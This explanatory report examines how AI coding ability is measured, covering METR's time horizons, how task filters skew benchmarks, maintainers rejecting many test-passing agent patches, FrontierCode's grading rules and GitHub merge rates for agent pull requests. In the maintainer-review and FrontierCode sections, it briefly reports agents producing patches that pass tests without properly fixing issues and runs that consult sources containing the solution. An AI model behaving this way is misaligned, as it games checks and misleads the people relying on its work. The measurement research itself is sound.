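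*AI 2027*, a forecast scenario from the AI Futures Project, included a faster-than-exponential trend line for time horizons. In August 2025, a commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted that the line put the 80% time horizon at four hours by the end of the year. The commenter took GPT-5's 25 minutes as strong evidence against the line. Mythos Preview then reached about four hours in early 2026, only months later than the line projected. One model close to the line doesn't confirm the forecast, but its result shows that a comparison based on a single model can quickly go out of date.

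Another possibility is that growth sped up once and has been steady since. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a clear acceleration in several measures around when the first reasoning models appeared in 2024. Developers train these models to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI cautions that tasks whose answers are harder to check may not have seen the same speed-up.

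Lee's figures fit this account. The time horizon rose from 4 to 40 minutes in the 21 months from GPT-4 to o1, doubling every 6.3 months. It then rose to 12 hours in the 14 months from o1 to Opus 4.6, doubling every 3.4 months. Even if Opus 4.6's true time horizon was five hours, the bottom of its interval, the doubling time after o1 would be 4.8 months, still shorter than before o1. So the speed-up since 2024 is probably real, but it's much less clear whether growth sped up again in 2026.

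Time horizons measured in hours may understate how much AI progress has sped up. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for models, so extending a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours. Leading models crossed most of the 2-to-30-minute range between GPT-4 and o1, when their time horizons were growing more slowly. Their time horizons then grew faster, even though difficulty was rising more steeply with task length.

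Whether growth counts as exponential also depends on the unit. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that, unlike the Celsius scale, no measure of AI capability has steps of equal size. On that view, a constant doubling time describes the length of METR's tasks and doesn't show that ability itself is growing exponentially.

METR's chart covers only public models, so it can miss recent changes inside AI companies. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, a separate METR report in November found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8). That figure comes from Anthropic's capability index and doesn't convert directly into a doubling time. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, TheZvi accepts that the public models alone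 could fit a one-off jump at Mythos Preview, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out.

Growth could also level off. Developers were able to expand reinforcement learning quickly while it was a small part of their computing costs, but further expansion gets harder as it becomes a large part. METR doesn't fit a curve that levels off because it has seen no sign of a slowdown, and the early part of such a curve looks exponential, so tiny differences in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

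To see what data would separate these possibilities, suppose the time horizon was exactly 12 hours in February 2026. Five assumed paths give these values:

| Assumed path | February 2027 | February 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 7 months | 39 hours | 129 hours |
| Doubles every 4.3 months | 83 hours | 575 hours |
| Doubles every 3.6 months | 121 hours | 1,220 hours |
| First doubling takes 3.6 months, each later one 10% less | 173 hours | 16,500 hours |
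| Starts close to the 3.6-month path, levels off at 200 hours | 78 hours | 173 hours |

After one year, the time horizon on the highest path is about 4.4 times that on the lowest. The upper limit of Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon was 13 times the lower limit, so we couldn't reliably tell the paths apart with a measurement that uncertain. After two years, the paths that start with a 3.6-month doubling time have separated widely, but telling them apart would require tasks that take people months or years.

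METR could learn more, sooner, by testing several generations of models on the same long tasks, with measured human times and no opportunity to cheat. But Lee calculates that at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and many experienced programmers would have to quit their jobs to do it. METR would also need several people per task, since some would fail, and the models' time horizons might double several times before METR finished timing people.

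## How does the choice of tasks change the result?

Long projects rarely become test tasks, partly because timing people on them is expensive. Test builders also reject work they can't describe clearly or grade automatically, so benchmark tasks are not a typical sample of programmers' work. This selection affects models' scores, how fast they seem to improve, and sometimes which of two models scores higher.

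### What the filters remove

A task usually has to pass five filters to get into a coding benchmark. Each would remove some of the work at Almanac, the invented date library:

| Filter | Why builders apply it | Almanac job that it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Self-contained | People and agents can start from the same files | Find out why one company gets wrong dates, when only its staff can see the server |
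| Clearly specified | A failure shows a lack of ability, not a wrong guess about what the user wanted | Decide whether to drop support for an old version of Python |
| Automatically gradable | Software can score thousands of attempts in the same way | Rewrite a confusing page of the manual |
| Affordable | Every model needs several attempts, and builders may also pay people to do the task | Spend six months adding the Hebrew and Islamic calendars |
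| Solvable by the people who check it | Someone has shown that the task is possible | Fix a crash that happens once a month and that nobody can reproduce |

The crash on 31 January passes all five because it has a clear symptom, a short fix and an answer a test can check. Naam argues that benchmarks are biased towards clear-cut tasks like this one because results must be judged mechanically.

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, their original study of time horizons, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that their tasks need much less background knowledge than the average task in the middle of a larger project. The issues they took from METR's own repository needed more of it. One issue required adding simple comments to ten Python files, which took a maintainer about five minutes and a contractor 93. Agents using models from 2024 failed all 30 attempts at it. The researchers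 thought the agents knew the project's tools better than the contractors did, but struggled with the larger context of a real codebase.

Some ways of filtering tasks make models look weaker. Kwa and colleagues made sure that each task had been completed by at least one person, sometimes a member of METR's staff. They also wrote 71 very short tasks and dropped the five that more than one tester failed. These checks remove faulty tasks, but they would also remove any task that a model can do and the testers can't. Cost limits can have the same effect. Epoch AI notes that AI systems can quickly find information in texts that most people would need days to read, and few benchmark builders would pay people to do that.

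Builders also consider how hard a task will be for models. According to a METR note by one of the researchers behind the time horizon, METR mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do in one or two years. Tasks that models won't be able to do for a decade are therefore probably under-represented, which would make progress look faster than it is across all software work.

Some benchmarks include only questions that the best models of the time got wrong. Kwa and colleagues give two examples: HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Choosing questions this way can make models seem to improve when they haven't. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly, and the benchmark's builders keep the 500 or so it gets wrong. The model's score on those questions is zero, but a new model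 with the same ability would get about 250 right.

### How METR's tasks differ from real work

Kwa and colleagues list five systematic differences between their tasks and real ones:

- **Automatic scoring.** A program determines the score, which restricts the form of the answer and leaves less room for judgement.
- **No other agents.** The agent doesn't have to coordinate or compete with anyone.
- **Loose resource limits.** Few tasks require careful use of something scarce, such as a fixed number of queries to a system.
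- **Few penalties for mistakes.** The agent can usually recover from an error, whereas one blunder can lose a game of chess.
- **Static environments.** Little changes unless the agent changes it. On a real project, colleagues may alter the same code while the agent is working.

The researchers add that no task requires a mouse and few require very high reliability. Lee points out that in real workplaces, goals can change during a project and people may disagree about whether the result is good. Witkin uses METR's list to argue that the tasks are contrived. Marcus objects to the lengths of the tasks because a software engineer may oversee projects that take months or years.

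These differences could mean that models do worse on real work, that they improve more slowly on it, or both. Slower improvement would matter much more for forecasts. Going from a 12-hour time horizon to 167 hours, or one working month, takes 3.8 doublings, which is about 14 months at METR's latest rate. If time horizons on real work were half as long but grew equally fast, reaching one working month would take 3.6 months longer. If they were the same length now but took twice as long to double, it would take 14 months longer.

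### Do models improve more slowly on messy tasks?

To find out, Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks for messiness. Each task got one point for every property it had from a list of 16 that they expected to be common in real work and hard for models, such as a changing environment, mistakes that can't be undone, scoring rules that the instructions don't fully explain, and no easy way for the agent to check its answer.

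The average score was 3.2, and no score was above 8. The researchers estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

The researchers then compared the agents' success on each task with the rate they would expect from its length. Each extra point of messiness lowered success by about 8 percentage points. At that rate, agents would do about 39 percentage points worse on a task with a messiness score of 8 than on an average task of the same length. The estimate can't be extended to something like a research paper, because at a score of 12 the expected drop would be 71 percentage points, which would often put the success rate below zero. The researchers also chose properties that seemed to make tasks hard for the models of the time, so the effect may be smaller for much older or newer models.

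But agents improved just as much on messier tasks. Between January 2023 and May 2025, success on tasks shorter than an hour rose by about 40 percentage points in both the messier and the cleaner group. This is good evidence that moderate messiness lowers success without slowing progress. The finding may not apply to very messy work, which the set didn't include, or to the fast growth of 2026, which came later.

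Making a task messier can also hurt people more than models. One task required finding a fact in the "AR report", which was somewhere in a collection of folders. For a messier version, the researchers gave the folders and files meaningless names and didn't name the report. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34% to 50%. In the original version, the file was called the "ARA report", so o1 often searched for the wrong name, found nothing and guessed. The rise could be partly due to chance, since there were only about a hundred runs.

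### The same method on other tasks

Kwa and colleagues also calculated time horizons from SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 mostly small Python fixes. The doubling time was about 70 days, compared with 104 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. The two sets of tasks give very different values for the weaker models:

| Model | 50% time horizon on METR's tasks | 50% time horizon on SWE-bench Verified |
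|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 minutes | 0.8 minutes |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (newer version) | 29 minutes | 17 minutes |
| o1 | 39 minutes | 51 minutes |

From Claude 3 Opus to o1, the time horizon grew about 6-fold on METR's tasks and 62-fold on SWE-bench Verified. The researchers think that errors in the human times probably explain some of the difference. METR estimated those times from OpenAI's time ranges. It assumed that every task in the "under 15 minutes" range took 3.9 minutes, but the four it timed had a geometric mean of 33 minutes. Two tasks from the range of one to four hours took about as long as METR had assumed. Weak models mostly solve the easiest tasks, so underestimating the length of those tasks shortens weak models' time horizons more than strong models' and exaggerates the growth. METR timed nobody on tasks in the range of 15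 minutes to an hour, which make up about half the benchmark, so there isn't enough data to correct the 70-day doubling time.

In July 2025, METR extended the method to benchmarks from other fields:

| Kind of task | 50% time horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, maths contests and science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer or website | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
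| Tesla's self-driving system | Measured differently | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | No meaningful value | – |

These values are rougher than the ones for METR's own tasks. For some benchmarks, METR had only an overall score and had to assume how steeply success falls with task length. Many of the human times were also estimates. When METR tried the same shortcut on its own tasks, the results were within a factor of two of those from the full method.

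A single missing skill can make a time horizon very short. OSWorld, which introduced a benchmark of simple computer tasks, attributed 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. Epoch AI reports that people typically took about 112 seconds per task and completed 73% of the tasks, while the best AI systems at the time completed a little over 40%.

The time-horizon method fails altogether when longer tasks aren't much harder. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend would give the model a time horizon of more than 1,000 minutes. But a question about a long video doesn't necessarily take more steps to answer, so the figure wouldn't measure the model's ability to do long tasks.

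Changing the tasks within one field can also shift the trend, as happened with Time Horizon 1.1. METR (2026) had no rigid criteria for choosing the new tasks. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 had a time horizon of 8.5 minutes on the original set and 3.6 minutes on the new one.

### Does training favour tasks that a computer can check?

Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answers. In its note on the limits of time horizons, METR points out that any task a program can grade can also be used for this training. Developers can therefore train a model on thousands of tasks that resemble a benchmark's, even if they never train it on the benchmark itself.

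If practice on checkable tasks carries over only partly to other work, benchmark scores will rise faster than general usefulness. Several findings fit this explanation, but none of them settles the matter:

- Kwa and colleagues found that agents often couldn't tell whether their answer was right without clear feedback, such as tests they could run. Two of the hardest tasks for their length required agents to work out a hidden function when each query was costly.
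- The same researchers consider reinforcement learning a possible cause of the faster growth in time horizons since 2024, but other things changed at the same time.
- Models did badly on METR's judgement tasks of November 2026, which software can't grade.

A program graded both the messy and the clean tasks, so developers could have trained models on tasks similar to either kind. The equal gains on the two kinds therefore don't necessarily count against the explanation.

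Success also depends on more than whether a computer can check the result. In OpenAI's data on its own research, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for the systems that run its models, even though code is often easier to test than a judgement about a training run. The coding tasks may have been longer, which could explain the gap.

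A better test would be to save copies of one model at several stages of reinforcement learning and have people grade each copy on work that no program can check. If those grades rose much more slowly than the benchmark scores, the training would be the likely reason for the gap.

### How a task mix can reverse a ranking

Suppose Almanac and similar projects have 200 jobs waiting, 80 of them clear bug reports and 120 vague requests. Model A succeeds at 90% of the clear jobs and 30% of the vague ones. Model B succeeds at 80% and 50%.

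A benchmark builder applies the usual filters to the 200 jobs. Most of the bug reports pass, but most of the vague requests don't, because the builder can't write fair tests for them:

| | Clear bug reports | Vague requests | Model A's score | Model B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 jobs | 80 | 120 | 54% | 62% |
| The 90 jobs that pass the filters | 72 | 18 | 78% | 74% |

Model B is better at the work as a whole, but Model A scores higher on the benchmark. Model A leads whenever more than two thirds of the tasks are clear bug reports. Adding more tasks that pass the same filters would shrink the margin of error without correcting the ranking, so people would become more confident in a wrong result.

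The example assumes that the 18 vague requests that pass the filters are as hard as the 102 that don't. The 18 would probably be easier, since the builder could write tests for them. Both models would then score higher on the benchmark than they should.

### What a test should report

Readers can judge how a test's tasks were likely to affect its results if the builders publish:

- where the tasks came from and how many each filter removed;
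- whether the builders looked at any model's results while choosing tasks;
- who checked that the tasks were possible, and how many of those people succeeded;
- how many tasks there are of each kind and length, how much weight each has, and how each model did on each group;
- for a new version, how the same models did on the old and new tasks.

METR staff wrote the shortest tasks before seeing any AI attempts at them, and METR released results for both versions of its task set. But without fixed selection criteria, other researchers could not follow the same rules to build a comparable set.

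Results for each group let readers calculate a score for their own mix of work. If half of a team's jobs are clear bug reports and half are vague requests, Model A would succeed at 60% of them and Model B at 65%, so Model B would suit the team better despite its lower benchmark score. Readers can't include kinds of job that the filters removed completely, because the benchmark has no results for them.

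## Would maintainers accept the code that passes the tests?

Even on the short, clear fixes that get into benchmarks, hidden tests check only what the code does when it runs. A maintainer also has to read the code, maintain it and build on it. In March 2026, METR asked maintainers to review patches that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers rejected more than half of the patches that had passed the tests. They also rejected about a third of the human-written patches in the study. After METR corrected for this, merge scores averaged 24 percentage points below test scores.

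### How METR ran the reviews

METR recruited four active maintainers by cold email. Two work on scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. These projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, and agents' pass rates on those tasks were close to their pass rates on all 500. The patches came from Epoch AI's runs of five models with the same scaffold: Claude 3.5 Sonnet (the older version), Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

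The maintainers reviewed 296 AI patches and 47 reference patches in private GitHub copies of the projects as they were before each fix. METR didn't tell them which patches came from an AI, though some may have guessed from the style or recognised a fix already in their project. Each maintainer also saw the same issue several times with different patches, but METR found no sign that this made them stricter or more lenient.

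For each patch, the maintainer either accepted it or requested changes, gave a reason, and estimated its progress towards a mergeable fix, from 0 to 100%. Unlike in a normal review, the maintainers couldn't run the project's automated checks, so METR told them that the patches had passed a set of tests. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, because the agents hadn't been told to write any. That helped the agents, since many maintainers would refuse a bug fix without a test.

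METR counted a patch as rejected, without a review, if it failed the hidden tests. Some of those patches may have been good, because OpenAI found many overly strict tests in this benchmark. As a check, maintainers looked at 31 failing patches for 27 issues, and METR found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid fix. METR hadn't picked these patches at random, but adjusting for that error rate barely changed its results.

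### How many passing patches did they accept?

METR published the average gap between test and merge scores both before its correction (34.9 points) and after it (24.2 points). Together with the 68% acceptance rate for human patches, these two gaps imply the averages themselves:

| Average across the five models | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| Passed the hidden tests | about 58% |
| Accepted by a maintainer, uncorrected | about 23% |
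| Accepted by a maintainer, corrected | about 33% |

The maintainers accepted about 39% of the patches that passed the tests, or 58% after the correction. METR summarizes that roughly half of the passing patches would not be merged, even after the correction. LeadDev reports that between half and two thirds were rejected, depending on the model.

Merge scores were lower than test scores in all three projects, with a corrected gap of 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Pytest had only one reviewer, so its larger gap could come from the project's standards or from that reviewer's strictness.

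METR had found something similar in August 2025, when it compared automatic scoring with holistic scoring, in which a person judges the whole change. It tested one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 18 much larger tasks. The human versions changed over 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the March study. METR's staff reviewed four changes that passed the tests and found none good enough to merge. This is weak evidence on its own, because if 39% of such changes were acceptable, four in a row would still be rejected about one time in seven.

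### Correcting for inconsistent reviewers

Maintainers can disagree about the same patch, and one maintainer may judge it differently on different days. To measure this, METR included the 47 human patches, all of which the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR treats this as the score that fully acceptable code would get, and divides by it:

corrected merge score = raw merge score / 0.68

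A model with a raw score of 34% therefore gets a corrected score of 50%. Test scores stay the same, because every reference patch passes the hidden tests.

The estimate of 68% is itself uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. Its standard error is √(0.68 × 0.32 / 47), or 6.8 points, which gives a 95% range of about 55% to 81%:

| True acceptance rate for human patches | Corrected score for a raw 34% | Average gap between test and merge scores |
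|---|---|---|
| 55% | 62% | 16 points |
| 68% | 50% | 24 points |
| 81% | 42% | 30 points |

METR's error bars leave out this uncertainty, so they are too narrow. But the gap would disappear only if maintainers accepted as few as 39% of human patches, far below the range.

The correction also assumes that reviewers are equally inconsistent on AI and human code, which may be wrong. If an unfamiliar style led them to reject half of the good AI patches, a raw 34% should be corrected to 68% rather than 50%. If they accepted some human patches because they recognised them, the 68% acceptance rate for human patches is too high and the corrected AI scores are too low.

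Dividing by 0.68 also assumes that reviewers never accept a bad patch. If they accepted one bad patch in ten, the share of test-passing patches that deserved a merge would be (0.39 − 0.10)/(0.68 − 0.10), or about half, instead of 58%.

Some evidence doesn't depend much on the correction. The maintainers rated the human patches as 90% of the way to mergeable on average, and rated about 85% of them at 80% or more, so many of the human patches they rejected were near misses. METR then counted any test-passing AI patch rated above 80% as a success. Even by this looser standard, and with no correction, the AI scores averaged 24 points below the test scores, a gap too large to be explained by fussiness about final details.

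### Why the maintainers rejected patches

Some rejected patches worked but were badly written. Others didn't fix the reported problem or broke other parts of the project. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR as attributing "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to basic functional errors.

The mix changed from model to model:

- Claude 3.7 Sonnet had many more patches accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but also more that passed the tests without properly fixing the issue.
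- Claude 4 Opus had hardly any more accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On many tasks, though, it moved from failing the tests to being rejected only for code quality.
- Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved mostly on code quality.
- GPT-5 was much weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

A pass rate would miss most of the difference between GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which passed the tests on 61 and 63 tasks.

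Better tests could catch the functional errors. When Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests for about half of SWE-bench Verified, 19.8% of previously passing patches failed. The maintainers in METR's study rejected about 61% of passing patches. The two studies used different agents and tasks, but the difference is big enough to suggest that better tests alone wouldn't catch all the patches maintainers would reject.

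METR thinks better prompting could probably fix many of the problems with code quality and project conventions. The agents couldn't revise their work after a review, so the study measures how often first drafts from models released between mid-2024 and September 2025 are ready to merge.

### From 50 minutes to 8

METR also converted both sets of results into time horizons, using OpenAI's estimates of how long the tasks take:

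| Model | Tasks passed, of 95 | 50% time horizon by tests | 50% time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (older version) | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude 4 Opus | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

METR calculates that the tests overstate Claude 4.5 Sonnet's time horizon about sevenfold. The ratio is about 2 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and about 20 for GPT-5, so no single factor converts a time horizon based on passing tests into one based on mergeable code. For example, dividing Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours by seven would not give its time horizon for mergeable code.

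These values are rough. Most SWE-bench Verified tasks take less than an hour, and several of the maintainers' values are shorter than nearly all of the tasks, so those values depend on extending the curve beyond the data. METR is confident only that time horizons based on the tests are much longer than those based on the maintainers' decisions.

The Decoder reports that Joel Becker, one of the researchers, expects such gaps to close quickly, because AI capabilities double every three to six months. A sevenfold gap is 2.8 doublings, or 8 to 17 months at that pace. By then, agents' time horizon by the maintainers' standard would match their current test-based one, but the test-based one would have grown too. The estimate assumes that the maintainers' time horizon doubles just as fast, and METR's data are far too noisy to check this.

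### Did merge scores improve more slowly?

Corrected merge scores rose by 9.6 points a year less than test scores. The standard error is 5.5 points, so the 95% range runs from about −1 to 20 and includes no difference at all. The result also depends heavily on which data go into it:

| Data | How much faster test scores rose, in points a year | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All five models, corrected | 9.6 | 5.5 |
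| All five models, uncorrected | 15.5 | 4.6 |
| Only models that led the benchmark at release (leaves out GPT-5) | 4.1 | 12.1 |
| scikit-learn | −12.1 | 10.0 |
| Sphinx | 21.4 | 7.6 |
| pytest | 23.7 | 10.5 |

On scikit-learn, merge scores actually rose faster than test scores. METR calls the overall result only weak evidence of slower improvement.

Even if the difference is real, the share of passing patches that were good enough to merge need not have shrunk. The first two rows of the table imply that test scores rose by about 28 points a year and corrected merge scores by about 18. If maintainers had accepted a constant 58% of passing patches, merge scores would have risen by about 16 points a year. The corrected scores rose slightly faster, so these data give no sign that models' code got worse as they got better at passing tests.

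Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?*, a blog post that reanalyses METR's merge scores, draws the much stronger conclusion that language models had not improved at programming for over a year. It compares three descriptions of the data: a rising line, a single step up in late 2024, and no change. It tests each by leaving out a data point, fitting the rest, and squaring the error in predicting the missing point. The average squared error was 0.0129 for the line, 0.0117 for the step and 0.0100 for no change, so assuming no change gave the most accurate predictions.

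Those numbers correspond to typical errors of 11.4, 10.8 and 10.0 points, which are nearly the same. With only five models, the method also puts the rising line at a disadvantage. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet is left out, the line is fitted to four models released in 2025 and extended back to mid-2024, so a little noise in those four can cause a large error. The flat line also wins partly because it leaves out the step up that the author sees in the same data.

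The corrected merge scores are also imprecise. With 95 tasks per model, each is uncertain by about 12 points either way. METR's trend would predict a gain of about 11 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which came out about seven months apart, and the data could easily miss an improvement of that size. They also don't cover the months after September 2025.

Readers who replied to *Are LLMs not getting better?* mostly questioned the choice of models. One pointed out that METR had mixed mid-sized models with flagships, which could blur a trend, and that the study stopped before Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, where many users noticed a jump. Another partly agreed with the post but argued that models improve in occasional jumps while scaffolds improve steadily. METR's study can't test that idea because all its patches came from one scaffold.

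The post's author acknowledged hearing about a later jump, but replied that nobody had measured merge rates as carefully for newer models. The closest evidence for those models comes from benchmarks that grade code by fixed rules based on maintainers' standards.

### FrontierCode and its grading rules

Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe a benchmark of 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects, which Cognition released in June 2026. Maintainers of the projects wrote the tasks and spent more than 40 hours on each. The agent gets a short description and the project's guidelines on testing and style, much as a new contributor would. The grading covers more than hidden tests can:

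| What is graded | How |
|---|---|
| Whether the code works | Hidden tests. On open-ended tasks, a language model first adapts them to details such as the function names the agent chose |
| Whether the agent's own tests are useful | They must fail on the old, broken code |
| Whether the project still builds and meets its style rules | Automatic commands |
| Whether the patch changes only what it should | Limits on files and lines, sometimes with a language model's judgement |
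| Whether the code is well written | A language model compares the patch with the maintainer's written criteria |

The maintainer decides which criteria are blockers, which a patch must meet to be mergeable. A patch that misses any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all criteria that it meets. At Almanac, the invented date library, the agent's fix added a second leap-year rule. If reusing the existing rule were a blocker, the fix would score zero. If it were an ordinary criterion with a tenth of the weight, the fix could still score 90%.

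The headline score is therefore an average across patches, not a merge rate. Blocked patches score zero and no patch can score above 100%, so the share of patches that clear every blocker is at least as high as the average and usually higher.

One task shows how strict a blocker can be. The agent had to create a single function for printing warnings in a C++ project and use it everywhere. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and printed the rest directly. The output was identical, but if someone later changed where the function sends warnings, the remaining lines would still go to the old place. A solution that misses this blocker scores zero, though a human contributor could probably fix the problem after one comment.

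The task writers looked for weak criteria by trying to get deliberately bad solutions to pass, then wrote valid solutions of a different kind to see whether the rules wrongly rejected them. Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer misjudged solutions than on SWE-Bench Pro, but this is Cognition's own analysis, and the company sells a coding agent, Devin. Cognition keeps the tasks private to avoid contamination.

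### The newest scores

In October, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced harder tasks from 55% more projects, including security fixes and speed improvements. Reference solutions change 89% more lines on average, and there are 43% more blockers. Many criteria test thoroughness, such as whether an agent fixing a bug in one place also finds the same bug in similar code.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop in points |
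|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

The eight models' scores were within 11 points of each other on version 1.1 and are spread over 28 points on version 2.0. Claude Fable 5.2 has since set the highest score, 49.1%, which Anthropic reported in November. Since blocked patches score zero, at least 49.1% of its attempts must have cleared every blocker.

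Scores on FrontierCode have risen quickly. In June, the best model scored 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks of the first version. By October, the best score on the 100-task subset of version 1.1 was 54.6%. Cognition revised the benchmark in between, so some of the 20-point rise may not reflect better models. But one rule in version 1.1 tends to lower scores, since runs that consult sources containing the solution get zero, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. The rise suggests that models are still getting better at writing mergeable code.

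FrontierCode may set a higher standard than maintainers apply in practice. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the code that the project merged, often because reviewers found subtle flaws in the original. In one case, an AI auditor discovered a security vulnerability in the merged code, and Cognition reported it to the project. The maintainers in METR's study likewise rejected about a third of the human patches that their own projects had merged.

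Results are easier to repeat with fixed rules than with fresh reviews, but the rules can miss problems that the maintainer who wrote them didn't foresee. Cognition could measure how often this happens by having maintainers review a sample of graded patches without knowing the scores or who wrote the patches, as METR did.

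## What do merge rates on GitHub show?

Merge rates on GitHub reflect people's real decisions about whether to accept agents' code into projects they use, whereas the maintainers in METR's study gave hypothetical verdicts on benchmark patches. The main dataset of these decisions, AIDev, had 2.7 million agent pull requests in the version that *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) used. Two published merge rates for the same agent can differ by about 40 percentage points, depending on which pull requests the researchers found, which ones they counted and what people were using the agent for. Within the same projects, agents' pull requests are mostly somewhat less likely to be merged than people's.

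### How do researchers find agents' pull requests?

For the first version of AIDev, Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025), in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, searched GitHub for traces that five agents leave:

| Agent | Trace | Pull requests found by 22 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | A branch (working copy of the code) with a name starting `codex/` | 411,621 |
| Devin | Devin's own bot account | 24,893 |
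| GitHub Copilot | A branch name starting `copilot/`, plus Copilot's account name | 16,531 |
| Cursor | A branch name starting `cursor/` | 1,981 |
| Claude Code | The words "Co-Authored-By: Claude" | 1,509 |

This method misses agents that leave no trace. *Agentic Much?* (2026) notes that users can remove the credit line, which makes the work look human. *Agent or Human?* (2026) cites a finding that 5.0% of the pull requests labeled as human in AIDev contain signs of an agent.

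Researchers find more pull requests that involve agents if they also search the commits, the saved sets of edits that make up a pull request. Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, did this for 349,156 pull requests opened between January 2025 and May 2026 that changed infrastructure code, which describes the servers, networks and permissions that software runs on. They call an agent "disclosed" if it opened the pull request or signed its description, and "silent" if only the commits show its involvement. Pull requests with silent agents outnumbered those with disclosed agents by 2.6 to 1.

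The method used to find an agent's pull requests can change the measured merge rate. Projects merged 86.6% of the pull requests in which a developer submitted Copilot's commits, but 70.3% of those that Copilot opened itself.

The human group can also include pull requests that people didn't write. Many projects use simple automation bots, such as Dependabot, which proposes updates to the outside software a project relies on. In Barrak and colleagues' data, projects merged 78.9% of people's pull requests and 51.8% of these bots'. Counting both as human would give a merge rate of about 69% and make agents look better by comparison.

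### Which pull requests count, and how long do they have?

Li and colleagues reported merged and rejected shares for projects with at least 500 stars (GitHub users star projects they like or want to follow). The rest were still open, so it's possible to calculate the merge rate both ways:

| Author | Merged, share of all | Rejected | Still open | Merged, share of closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 76.8% | 16.1% | 7.1% | 83% |
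| OpenAI Codex | 65.3% | 21.3% | 13.4% | 75% |
| Claude Code | 52.5% | 32.7% | 14.8% | 62% |
| Cursor | 51.4% | 21.5% | 27.1% | 71% |
| Devin | 48.9% | 48.4% | 2.7% | 50% |
| GitHub Copilot | 38.2% | 32.1% | 29.7% | 54% |

Copilot's merge rate is 11 percentage points below Devin's if every pull request counts, but 4 points above it if only closed ones do. Counting open pull requests as failures penalises an agent whose work is recent or slow to review. Leaving them out assumes that they will eventually be merged at the same rate as the closed ones, which is doubtful if maintainers are ignoring them.

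Some of these pull requests had very little time to be merged or closed. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, examined a later AIDev release and found that its last recorded merge or closure came less than four hours after its last pull request. Russo collected the outcomes of human pull requests 11 months later, and 8.1% of the resolved ones had still been open at AIDev's cut-off. A fairer method gives every pull request the same waiting time, such as 30 days.

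Draft pull requests also lower the merge rate. *Beyond Simpson's Paradox* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports on 528 Copilot pull requests that credited no co-author. More than half had "WIP" (work in progress) in the title. Excluding those drafts raised the merge rate from 6.2% to 13.3%.

### Merge rates by agent and by kind of change

The 2026 release of AIDev, which Li, Zhang and Hassan (2026) describe in *AIDev*, has 932,791 pull requests. Most studies use a selection of 33,596 from 2,807 projects with more than 100 stars. The table below compares the 2025 results with rates calculated from the counts that Kraishan (2026) gives in *Not All Agents Are Equal* for this selection, and with a 2026 tracker, Amplifying's *Coding Agents*:

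| Author | 500 stars or more, to June 2025 | More than 100 stars, to July 2025 | Amplifying's tracker, 2026 |
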